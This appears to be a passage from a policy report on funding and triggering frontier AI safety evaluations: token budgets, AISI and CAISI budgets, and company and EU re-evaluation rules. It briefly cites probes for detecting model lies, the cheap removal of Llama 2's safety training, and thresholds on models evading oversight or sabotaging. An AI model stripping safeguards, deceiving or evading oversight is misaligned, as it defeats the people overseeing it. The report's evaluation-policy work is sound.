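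That figure is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but a safety test that uses it as a stopping point will probably end too soon. Past the point where the average cost per success is lowest, each additional success costs more than the average so far. That makes it poor value for a business, but it may be the first sign of a dangerous ability.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model on 100 cyber tasks. The evaluator runs each task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, reruns the failures at 10 million, and reruns the tasks that still fail at 50 million.

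| Budget per run | Tasks attempted | Tasks solved | Most tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 100 | 60 | 250 million |
| 10 million | 40 | 10 | 400 million |
| 50 million | 30 | Not yet known | 1.5 billion |
| Total | | | 2.15 billion |

Running all 100 tasks at 50 million tokens each would take up to 5 billion tokens, so the staged test needs less than half as many. With five runs per task, the totals would be 10.75 billion for the staged test and 25 billion for running every task at 50 million.

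But the saving depends on whether the software stops each run when the agent succeeds. If it does, the 60 easiest tasks use at most 2.5 million tokens each, even when the limit is 50 million, and the next 10 use at most 10 million each. Running every task once at the top limit would then use at most 1.75 billion tokens. The staged version uses more tokens because it restarts failed attempts from the beginning. The evaluator could avoid that by saving each failed run and resuming it with a higher limit.

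Staging therefore saves the most compute when agents aren't told that they have succeeded and continue to the end of their budget. It also lets a funder see the results of the cheaper runs before paying for the 50-million-token runs, which account for 70% of the total.

The low-cost results can mislead the funder. An agent that fails at 2.5 million tokens and succeeds at 10 million has had both a larger budget and a second try, so some of the 10 extra successes may be luck. The evaluator can estimate how many by rerunning some of the failures at 2.5 million. The test also doesn't show how reliably the model solves the 60 tasks it solved first, since the model never attempts them again.

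The more serious mistake would be to stop after the 10-million-token runs because they added only 10 tasks. An evaluator who did this would miss the 8% of AISI's cyber tasks that agents solved only with 10 million tokens or more. Evaluators also can't safely use older models' results to decide which tasks to skip, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

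Cutting a long run short also differs from giving an agent a small budget from the start. METR notes that a person who expects to work for a day will plan differently from one who expects to work for a week, and an agent that knows its budget may do the same. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, but an evaluator who wants comparable results should at least tell the agent the same thing about its budget at every stage.

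Evaluators would save far more if they could predict the results of expensive tests from cheap ones. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each task and found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks. However, they found it hard to predict which tasks a new model would solve for the first time. A funder can therefore use a cheap test to learn that a model is better than the last one and deserves a closer look, but the evaluator still has to pay for long runs to learn which new tasks it can do.

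### When tokens are the wrong thing to buy

An evaluator with more money could also ask for more data or better access to the model. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure which of these helps most in a set of audit experiments, where a small network called a probe does the auditing. For each combination of access, number of queries and probe size, they made 64 runs with different random starting points and used the best one for their level curves.

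The fairness audit estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, which can range from 0 to 1. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from internal access makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

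In the manipulation audit, where the developer swaps one answer for another, an auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, with any number of queries and any size of probe. More money would not have helped without more access. The auditor did better after seeing the model's raw score, and improved further with access to its last internal layer and then its first. Extra queries also helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the auditor could see more than the predictions.

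Lie detection fell in between. The researchers tested four open-weight language models with up to 72 billion parameters, and measured the chance that the probe would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. That chance was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, so access to one layer helped more than a thirtyfold increase in data. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it rose to 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing, which suggests that an auditor could settle for limited internal access and spend the rest of its effort on data.

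The trade-off between transcripts and layer access varied between models, though. For Mistral's model, extra transcripts could make up for missing layers, and deeper layers kept helping. The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, with the average falling from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and all the data. For some types of lie, more access or more data made the result worse.

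Researchers also need every level of access and the correct answers to draw the curves, which outside auditors lack. They have to use models they control and hope that the curves apply to other models. The experiments also didn't vary the token budget, so they don't show whether a larger one can make up for limited access. Someone could test this by varying the token budget, the number of attempts and the depth of access for one open-weight model on the same set of hacking tasks.

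Until then, evaluators can get some guidance from how runs fail. If runs end because they run out of tokens, the evaluator should buy more. If the model refuses, a version without safety training will help more than a larger budget. If it repeats the same wrong answer, the evaluator could try other tools or prompts before concluding that the model is weak.

### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice sets a guideline of 20 business days for most evaluations and has rules on evaluators' expertise, access and compute. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), independent external evaluators must have relevant technical expertise, academic or professional. They must also receive adequate access, which can include the model's internals and the versions with the fewest safety measures. A developer can do without external evaluators if it has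 already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find any despite reasonable efforts.

The demands on compute follow from the code's quality standards. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for evaluations to be as accurate as is scientifically possible in their setting. It lists ways to demonstrate this, including large enough samples, adequate statistical power, detailed inspection of what the model did, and repeated runs under different conditions. The code's appendix on elicitation, again as summarized by the Future of Life Institute (2025), requires at least state-of-the-art methods for eliciting a model's capabilities, and gives adapting test-time compute as an example. An evaluation that stopped at 2.5 million tokens while the curve was still rising would be hard to defend under these rules, although none of them specifies a token count.

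Under the elicitation rule, effort should also match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. This can make the budget lower than the minimum informative one, because attackers may not be able to afford enough compute to reach the plateau, in which case the evaluator need not pay for it either. In hacking, however, attackers can afford a great deal. For the separate purpose of protecting models from outside attack, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* describes a non-state group of about ten professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, so a tenth of that group's budget would buy roughly 10,000 such runs.

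The attacker's budget also buys more tokens each year as prices fall, so an evaluator who tests only what an attacker can afford on release day will understate the risk for most of the time the model is in use.

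## Who pays for evaluations now, and how much?

Governments, developers and philanthropic donors all pay for safety evaluations, and the clearest figures are for two government institutes. Britain plans to give AISI £60 million a year until 2030. The United States gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026, and as of late November 2026, Congress had not settled CAISI's 2027 budget.

News reports on American funding often cite sums from different stages of the budget process. The president requests money for an agency. Congress may pass a law that authorises spending up to some level, but the agency can't spend anything until Congress also appropriates the money. CAISI's funding for 2027 is reported as $20 million, $27 million or $100 million, depending on the stage, but CAISI can't spend any of these sums.

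### Britain's flat budget

In October 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published research budgets that gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, or £240 million in all (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, the money is for "planned activity to maintain current operations". The drop to £60 million is a 9% cut in cash terms. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million of 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than the £66 million did in 2025/26.

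A budget fixed for four years helps AISI maintain standing capacity, since it can hire without waiting for the next year's settlement. But it leaves little room for longer tasks and larger token budgets. If testing each model costs more every year, AISI will have to test fewer models, cut something else or ask for more money.

DSIT could increase AISI's allocation. It plans to move some funding between years, take money from programmes that underspend, and put more into work that is going well. It also warns that its figures are a guide and may not match what it eventually spends. DSIT says it will look for opportunities to increase the allocation for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which appears in the same table, but AISI's footnote contains no such promise.

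The AI Security Institute (AISI) spends only part of this money on evaluations. It also looks for ways to keep AI systems under human control and to make society more resilient to them, and it is putting more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers. DSIT gives a single figure for the whole institute, so the £60 million is best read as an upper limit on what AISI will spend on testing each year.

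AISI also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in Britain's public research and supercomputing programmes. The figure is the value of the programmes, and AISI can't spend it on anything else. The machines are useful for AISI's own experiments and for running open-weight models, which anyone can download, but much less useful for testing an unreleased model that runs on its developer's servers.

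### Three years at $10 million

CAISI receives a small part of the money Congress gives its parent agency, NIST. In January 2026, Congress passed the spending bill for fiscal 2026, which ended that September. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the accompanying statement, which directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million to CAISI. CAISI therefore has no guaranteed minimum.

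CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. So its regular funding stayed the same while the models became much more expensive to test.

A loan has covered part of CAISI's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts $10 million that CAISI received over fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund that pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. IFP therefore puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million. Since February 2024, the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of new investments, and since May 2025 it has preferred full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). CAISI may therefore have to repay some of the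 loan from a later budget.

The loan probably explains why comparisons with Britain disagree. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put it at about eight times. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is 5.9 times $15 million, and £60 million is 8 times $10 million. Both ratios are reasonable, but only the second is based on what CAISI gets from Congress every year.

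Some of CAISI's problems are financial. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that recruiting them even temporarily into government takes resources. More money would not solve all of CAISI's problems, however. The Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

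### Three proposals for 2027

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. IFP breaks this down into an $11 million base and $16 million for new work, including rapid testing of frontier models and evaluations of Chinese ones. Officials drew up the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. These models are much better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own, and IFP thinks the request is already too low as a result.

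In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill by the Republican representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI permanently in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice what CAISI receives now, but $7 million less than the White House requested for 2027.

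Obernolte himself called the $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment because he accepted that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill. A month later, Obernolte told Kratsios at the hearing that he still expected CAISI to need closer to $100 million.

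Anyone writing that clause would face Obernolte's problem, because Congress has to set a sum for each year up to 2032 for testing models that nobody has built yet. A low figure could leave CAISI unable to test them properly, but colleagues might reject a high one because Obernolte couldn't show what the money was for.

An authorisation provides no money, and the appropriations for 2027 are late. The House Appropriations Committee passed its bill for the Commerce Department and science agencies by 32 votes to 28, along party lines, according to ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*. The Senate committee was still preparing its own version on 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). A summary by the Senate committee's Republican majority, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI.

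Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law has kept the government running since then, but it expires on 11 December. Another stopgap would by default hold most funding at existing levels and exclude money for new programmes, according to Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026). That would keep CAISI at the $10 million rate for longer.

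Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies. On 23 November the White House sent Congress a list of requested anomalies, including $5 billion for missile defence and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious diseases. Without its own anomaly, CAISI would have to wait for a regular spending bill to begin the $16 million of new work.

| Recipient and period | Sum | Status in late November 2026 | Source |
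|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | Budgeted | DSIT |
| AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Planned | DSIT |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI, fiscal 2025 and 2026 | $10 million in total | Lent | IFP |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Requested | IFP |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | In a bill that one House committee has approved | Roll Call |
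| CAISI, under Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn | Roll Call |

### What would CAISI need?

IFP has made the most detailed public attempt to answer Obernolte's question. It worked out what staff CAISI would need for each task the Trump administration has given it, then checked the results against staffing at similar bodies such as AISI. It concluded that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million.

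The limited version would run basic evaluations of the main risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and write baseline standards. It would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The White House's request of $27 million would pay for roughly this. The equipped version could carry out everything the administration has asked for, and IFP divides most of its work into four parts:

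- Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million.
- Monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations would cost $13.7 million.
- Sharing the findings, working with industry and shaping international standards would cost $10.2 million.
- Bringing AI experts into government would cost $3.5 million.

These add up to $52 million. The other $32 million would pay for leadership and support staff, overheads, outside contractors and computing. Running evaluations and monitoring the field would together take up only about a sixth of an $84 million CAISI budget.

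Most of the estimate depends on staff costs. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. That gives about $350,000 per employee, so the $52 million would pay for roughly 150 people. IFP applies the same rate to everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. If the average cost per person were $400,000, those 150 people would cost another $7.5 million a year.

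The estimate could also be too high. Other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, have their own weapons experts and could develop some of the tests. IFP also leaves most general capability testing to industry, which already does it well. But testing for hidden backdoors and for resistance to attack is still an open research problem, and IFP thinks many more people could usefully work on it. IFP kept its staffing estimates for this work conservative because people outside government can do much of it.

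IFP assumes the new tests will last for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI could hire engineers to build them and later move those engineers to other work. Recent experience suggests this is too optimistic. Within months, most biology benchmarks stopped being useful for ruling out danger, and METR called even its enlarged set of software tasks nearly saturated. If CAISI has to keep replacing its tests, the $24.6 million will be a permanent cost, and it may well grow as the tasks get longer.

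IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its government budget that Britain spends on AISI. That figure reflects the size of the American budget more than the cost of testing. Both countries' institutes receive models from many of the same companies, and a larger national budget doesn't make a test more expensive.

If Congress doesn't provide the money, the administration could find some of it elsewhere. NIST has about $1.1 billion for its core research, and IFP considers roughly 70% of that flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $27 million to $84 million would take about 7% of the flexible money and leave less for NIST's other laboratories. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to run evaluations for them, but IFP doubts this would bring in enough for even the limited version.

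### Does 8% cover the computing?

IFP budgets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, and contractors and grants at 10%. For the equipped CAISI, the $84 million total implies about $5.7 million a year for computing and $7.1 million for contractors and grants. The same percentages give the limited version about $1.8 million and $2.2 million.

Whether this is enough depends mainly on how long evaluators let each agent run. A test of 100 tasks with five runs per task requires 500 runs for each model. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 500 runs would cost about $5,000. If cost rises in proportion to the limit, a run with a limit of 1 billion tokens would cost about $200, and 500 runs would cost about $100,000. Epoch AI's single run on one of its largest programming tasks cost $2,600.

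| Cost of one run | Cost of testing one model | Tests a year, equipped CAISI | Tests a year, limited CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,000 | About 1,140 | About 350 |
| $200 | $100,000 | About 57 | About 17 |
| $2,600 | $1.3 million | About 4 | About 1 |

If CAISI tested 20 models a year in four fields, it would run 80 tests. At $10 a run, these would cost $400,000, which even the limited version's budget would easily cover. At $200 a run, they would cost $8 million, well over the equipped version's whole computing budget. So 8% is more than enough for the cyber tests AISI runs now, but too little if evaluators need 20 times as many tokens. They might need that many, since all ten models AISI tested on its capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

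Several things could lower the bill. The price of a given level of performance is falling quickly, and CAISI could save its longest runs for the few models that do unusually well on shorter ones. A developer might also let CAISI query its models for free. But evaluators usually have to try several scaffolds, which multiplies the number of runs, and longer runs produce more text for staff to read. IFP points out that evaluators must go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out why it succeeded or failed. A larger computing budget would therefore require more staff.

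Human studies would strain the contractor budget further. If each laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, two a year would take more than half of the equipped CAISI's $7.1 million for contractors, and one would take most of the limited version's $2.2 million. A fixed percentage is convenient for a first budget, but the cost of these studies depends little on how many people CAISI employs.

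### Companies and donors

The European Union's code of practice leaves much of the cost of evaluation to developers. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, also buys technical help through public tenders.

It is difficult for outsiders to estimate what developers spend on their own evaluations, even when a company describes every test it ran, because a developer doesn't pay the public price to use its own model and the engineers who draw out the model's abilities may also be doing other research. Developers also bear part of the cost of outside evaluations, since their employees spend paid time on them.

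Companies and donors sometimes pay together, as the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio did for Active Site's trial. The AI Safety Fund, also privately funded, has over $10 million in total. That is about as much as Congress gives CAISI in a year, and would pay for about five trials like Active Site's.

Private money could also reach CAISI. A bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including fellowships and joint projects with industry. IFP favours the idea but thinks CAISI would still need Congress to pay for its core work. Some of the most likely corporate donors would be companies whose models CAISI tests.

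## What sets off further evaluation under today's rules?

Seven kinds of event can set off further evaluation of a model under today's rules:

- Its training uses more than a set amount of compute.
- It scores above a set level on a benchmark.
- It improves a lot on the last model that the developer evaluated in full.
- A set period of time passes.
- A test finds a dangerous capability, or can't rule one out.
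- The developer changes how people can use the model, or which safeguards protect it.
- Something goes wrong.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union each use several of these triggers. All expect the developer to do extra work after a trigger, but none sets aside money for it.

### Triggers that need no test

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, then by roughly six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 operations, which is the European Union's threshold. A compute trigger therefore costs almost nothing to check and can apply months before there is a model to test.

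But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for deciding who may use which AI systems, point out that the relationship between compute and capability changes as training methods become more efficient. They would look closely at any model trained with a lot of compute, but would not skip the tests just because a model used little. Training compute also leaves out the compute people spend when they use the model, which made a large difference in AISI's cyber tests.

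Elapsed time is just as easy to observe, and nobody can dispute it. Regular evaluations also pick up the effect of better prompts and tools, which can make a model more capable without any new training. But the interval is hard to choose. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, having found that the shorter one made teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly (Anthropic, 2026). However, METR's time horizon estimates suggest that frontier models can improve a lot in six months.

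A developer also knows in advance when it will change a model's deployment or safeguards, so this trigger can fire before the change takes effect. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should list the assumptions behind its findings, and that the findings should lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They say conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and later that month used it to power "dots", a set of always-on agents. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about dots to the model's system card. An evaluation of how a model answers users' questions may not cover everything it could do as an always-on agent.

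The trigger fails if nobody recognises the change as important, or if someone other than the developer makes it. Anyone can modify an open-weight model after downloading it, and the developer may never find out. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. An evaluation that relied on that training would no longer apply to the modified model, and no rule would require a new one.

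### Triggers that need a cheap test

A benchmark score takes a few days to obtain and can trigger further evaluation as soon as there is a working model, or even a partly trained one. This trigger is most useful for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that such developers can adapt, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and a threshold for general capability, then adds thresholds for specific hazards later. A company with a weak model can therefore avoid paying for specialised biology and cyber tests until its model's general capability makes them worthwhile.

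A fixed score threshold stops distinguishing between frontier models once every new one passes it, as has happened with expert level on AISI's biology questions. A model can also score too high because it saw the questions in training.

Developers can avoid the first problem by measuring a model's gain over an earlier one, but then they have to choose which earlier model to compare it with. Suppose a rule requires a full evaluation after a fourfold gain, and a company follows a fully evaluated model with two more, each three times as capable as the one before. Neither new model sets off the trigger if the company compares it with its immediate predecessor, but the second does if the company compares it with the fully evaluated model, because that gain is ninefold. Measuring gains also requires a test on which the earlier model scored well below the maximum, since two models that both score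 98% look alike even if one is much more capable.

### Triggers that come late

Tests for dangerous capabilities give more direct evidence of danger than compute or general benchmarks, but they cost more and come later, often when a company is preparing to release the model or is already using it internally. They also show the presence of a capability more reliably than its absence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

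It therefore matters whether a rule requires further work when a test finds a dangerous capability or when it can't rule one out. The second version is safer because it applies while the evidence is still incomplete, but as models improve, it can end up applying all the time. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but added that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic therefore fell back on measuring the gain over an earlier model, and decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

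An incident is the last trigger to fire, because the failure has already happened. Observing it costs evaluators nothing, but it may have done others serious harm. It also depends on somebody noticing and reporting the problem. However, an incident can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI contained its own evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident, together with early test results for Astra, as adding urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

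### Anthropic: from numbers to judgement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, and its triggers have become less precise over time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, had an explicit two-step rule. A preliminary assessment first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. The answer was yes if either of two conditions held:

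- The model's gain on automated tests in risky fields was equivalent to at least four times as much "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of improving performance had accumulated.

Effective compute expresses a performance gain as the amount of extra training that would have produced it. A fourfold increase means the new model does as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute. A better algorithm counts as much as a bigger training run, which removes one of the main weaknesses of a compute trigger. Anthropic described effective compute as fairly new and an open research question. It couldn't yet use it for improvements made after training, so it measured those in months instead.

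If neither condition held, the policy required no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order it. If either did, Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month. The assessment included working out how someone might misuse the model, testing a version without its safety training, trying to match the effort of a realistic attacker, and forecasting how results might change before the next round. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and test for the next threshold up.

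The 2025 policy also used an easier test to decide when to begin a harder one. Once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would start testing whether the model could automate AI research. If a model could not yet do those tasks, Anthropic treated that as enough to rule out the ability to automate AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces this procedure with regular Risk Reports. The policy has been completely rewritten, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly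 greater risks than those earlier models, either by acting against its operators' intentions or by automating research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

Neither case has a numerical threshold. Anthropic has good reasons for this, having found that fixed tests can miss new risks and that its most accurate tests change frequently. But outsiders can no longer check whether a trigger has been met. In the internal case, the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, so the deadline doesn't limit how long Anthropic can take to make it.

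The baseline for comparison has also changed. Under the 2025 policy, it was the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. Now any public analysis of the relevant risks counts, including one in a system card, so the baseline can rise with every release. A series of moderate improvements might therefore never require a separate analysis, though the next Risk Report would still have to cover the models.

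The required work is also less specific. The policy requires an analysis of the model's risks, and Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating them, for example through capability evaluations. The policy doesn't specify new tests or how thorough they should be.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if it both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information that an expert would need to judge the risk. To cross that threshold, a model would have to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or contribute to roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review at any time.

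Anthropic's policy has become less specific about resources for evaluation. The first version specified 1% of compute for elicitation, according to the changelog. A fixed share is useful for planning an evaluation budget because the amount rises as the company uses more compute. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected of attackers. The 2025 policy included an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security, but it gave no such share for evaluation. The Responsible Scaling Officer now oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy does not define "sufficient".

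### OpenAI: a trigger that fired

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capability areas, including biology and chemistry. It combines automated tests, which the company can run often, with "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds in September 2026, and its handling of Astra shows how a trigger can work.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cyber. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access,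 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The sequence took 25 days from the first announcement. It is a good example of a dangerous-capability trigger set off by uncertainty. Had OpenAI waited for proof, it would have needed the results of the later evaluations to justify running them. OpenAI could probably move this quickly partly because it controlled the model and could put its own staff and computers to work immediately.

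The case is weaker evidence of how the framework would perform under pressure, because the early result was alarming and came from OpenAI's own tests. A developer with a more ambiguous result and a release date to meet would have more room to decide that no deep dive was necessary.

### Google DeepMind: a cheap check before the full assessment

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest two-step rule of the three current company policies. The company runs a full "critical capability assessment" before first releasing a new frontier model externally, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, it starts with a cheaper check.

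That check usually takes place after each new round of post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its main training. Staff look at where the version came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. They order another full assessment if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if they also believe the increase could materially undermine the case for accepting the model's risks.

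The full assessment relies on "early warning evaluations", which test for the specific dangers that Google DeepMind has identified. The company sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical capability levels so that a model triggers an alert if it might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves stronger safeguards. But if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too low, but it also means the same company sets the threshold, investigates when a model reaches it and decides whether to change it.

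The second condition for repeating the full assessment is hard to apply because staff have to judge whether a gain could be dangerous before they have run the tests that would tell them. Every staged scheme has this problem, but Google DeepMind leaves more room for error by giving no figure for what counts as a "material" increase. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the policy, finds one of its lower thresholds similarly vague. That threshold concerns a model's ability to evade human oversight, and it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

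Under its framework, Google DeepMind will involve internal and external experts "as needed" and try to use appropriate amounts of inference compute in its tests, but it does not promise extra resources.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and manage its risks, unless it persuades the European Commission that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, for instance after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

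This trigger applies early and requires little judgement, but each model crosses the threshold only once. A model that used 10^26 operations has the same legal status as one that barely passed 10^25. The threshold therefore separates models that need evaluation from those that generally don't, but it doesn't help decide which frontier model deserves a laboratory study. In 2023, an American executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but the government revoked the order in January 2025.

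The code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act, adds triggers for later stages. Developers that sign it carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at points they choose, based on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development or the tools available to the model. If these evaluations, monitoring after release or a serious incident raise concerns, the developer must broaden, deepen or fully repeat its assessment.

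Developers must also update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. Those grounds could come from further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model or a serious incident. Developers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

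The code covers the widest range of triggers of all these rules, and it is the only one under which a lighter test, an incident and the passage of time can each require further evaluation. But it lets developers choose the trigger points for the lighter tests. It also goes further than the company policies on resources, because signatories' management must ensure that the people responsible for managing risk have appropriate staff, money and computing power. Again, it sets no amount, and the developer has to find the money.

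Company policies are beginning to have legal force too. GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes policies of this kind as a foundation for the AI Act and for new laws in California and New York. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law may have the unwanted effect of encouraging vague triggers, because it is easier to show that a company has broken a promise to re-evaluate after a fourfold gain than a promise to re-evaluate after a "significant" one.

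### Who pays when a trigger fires

The table compares the rules, including Anthropic's earlier policy because its numbers are the most exact.

| Rule | What sets it off | Level | Work that follows | Who pays | Extra resources promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (replaced) | Gain over the last fully assessed model, or elapsed time | Fourfold effective compute, or six months | Comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month | Developer | "Sufficient", with no amount |
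| Anthropic, 2026 | Elapsed time, or gain over models already analysed | Three to six months, or "significantly more capable" | Risk Report, or separate analysis of one model | Developer; no stated rule on paying outside reviewers | "Sufficient", with no amount |
| OpenAI, as applied to Astra | Dangerous-capability result | Can't rule out the Critical level | Additional evaluations | Developer | No amount |
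| Google DeepMind, 2026 | First release, or gain over the last assessed version | "Material" increase that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Critical capability assessment | Developer | None |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 operations | Model evaluation and risk management | Developer | None |
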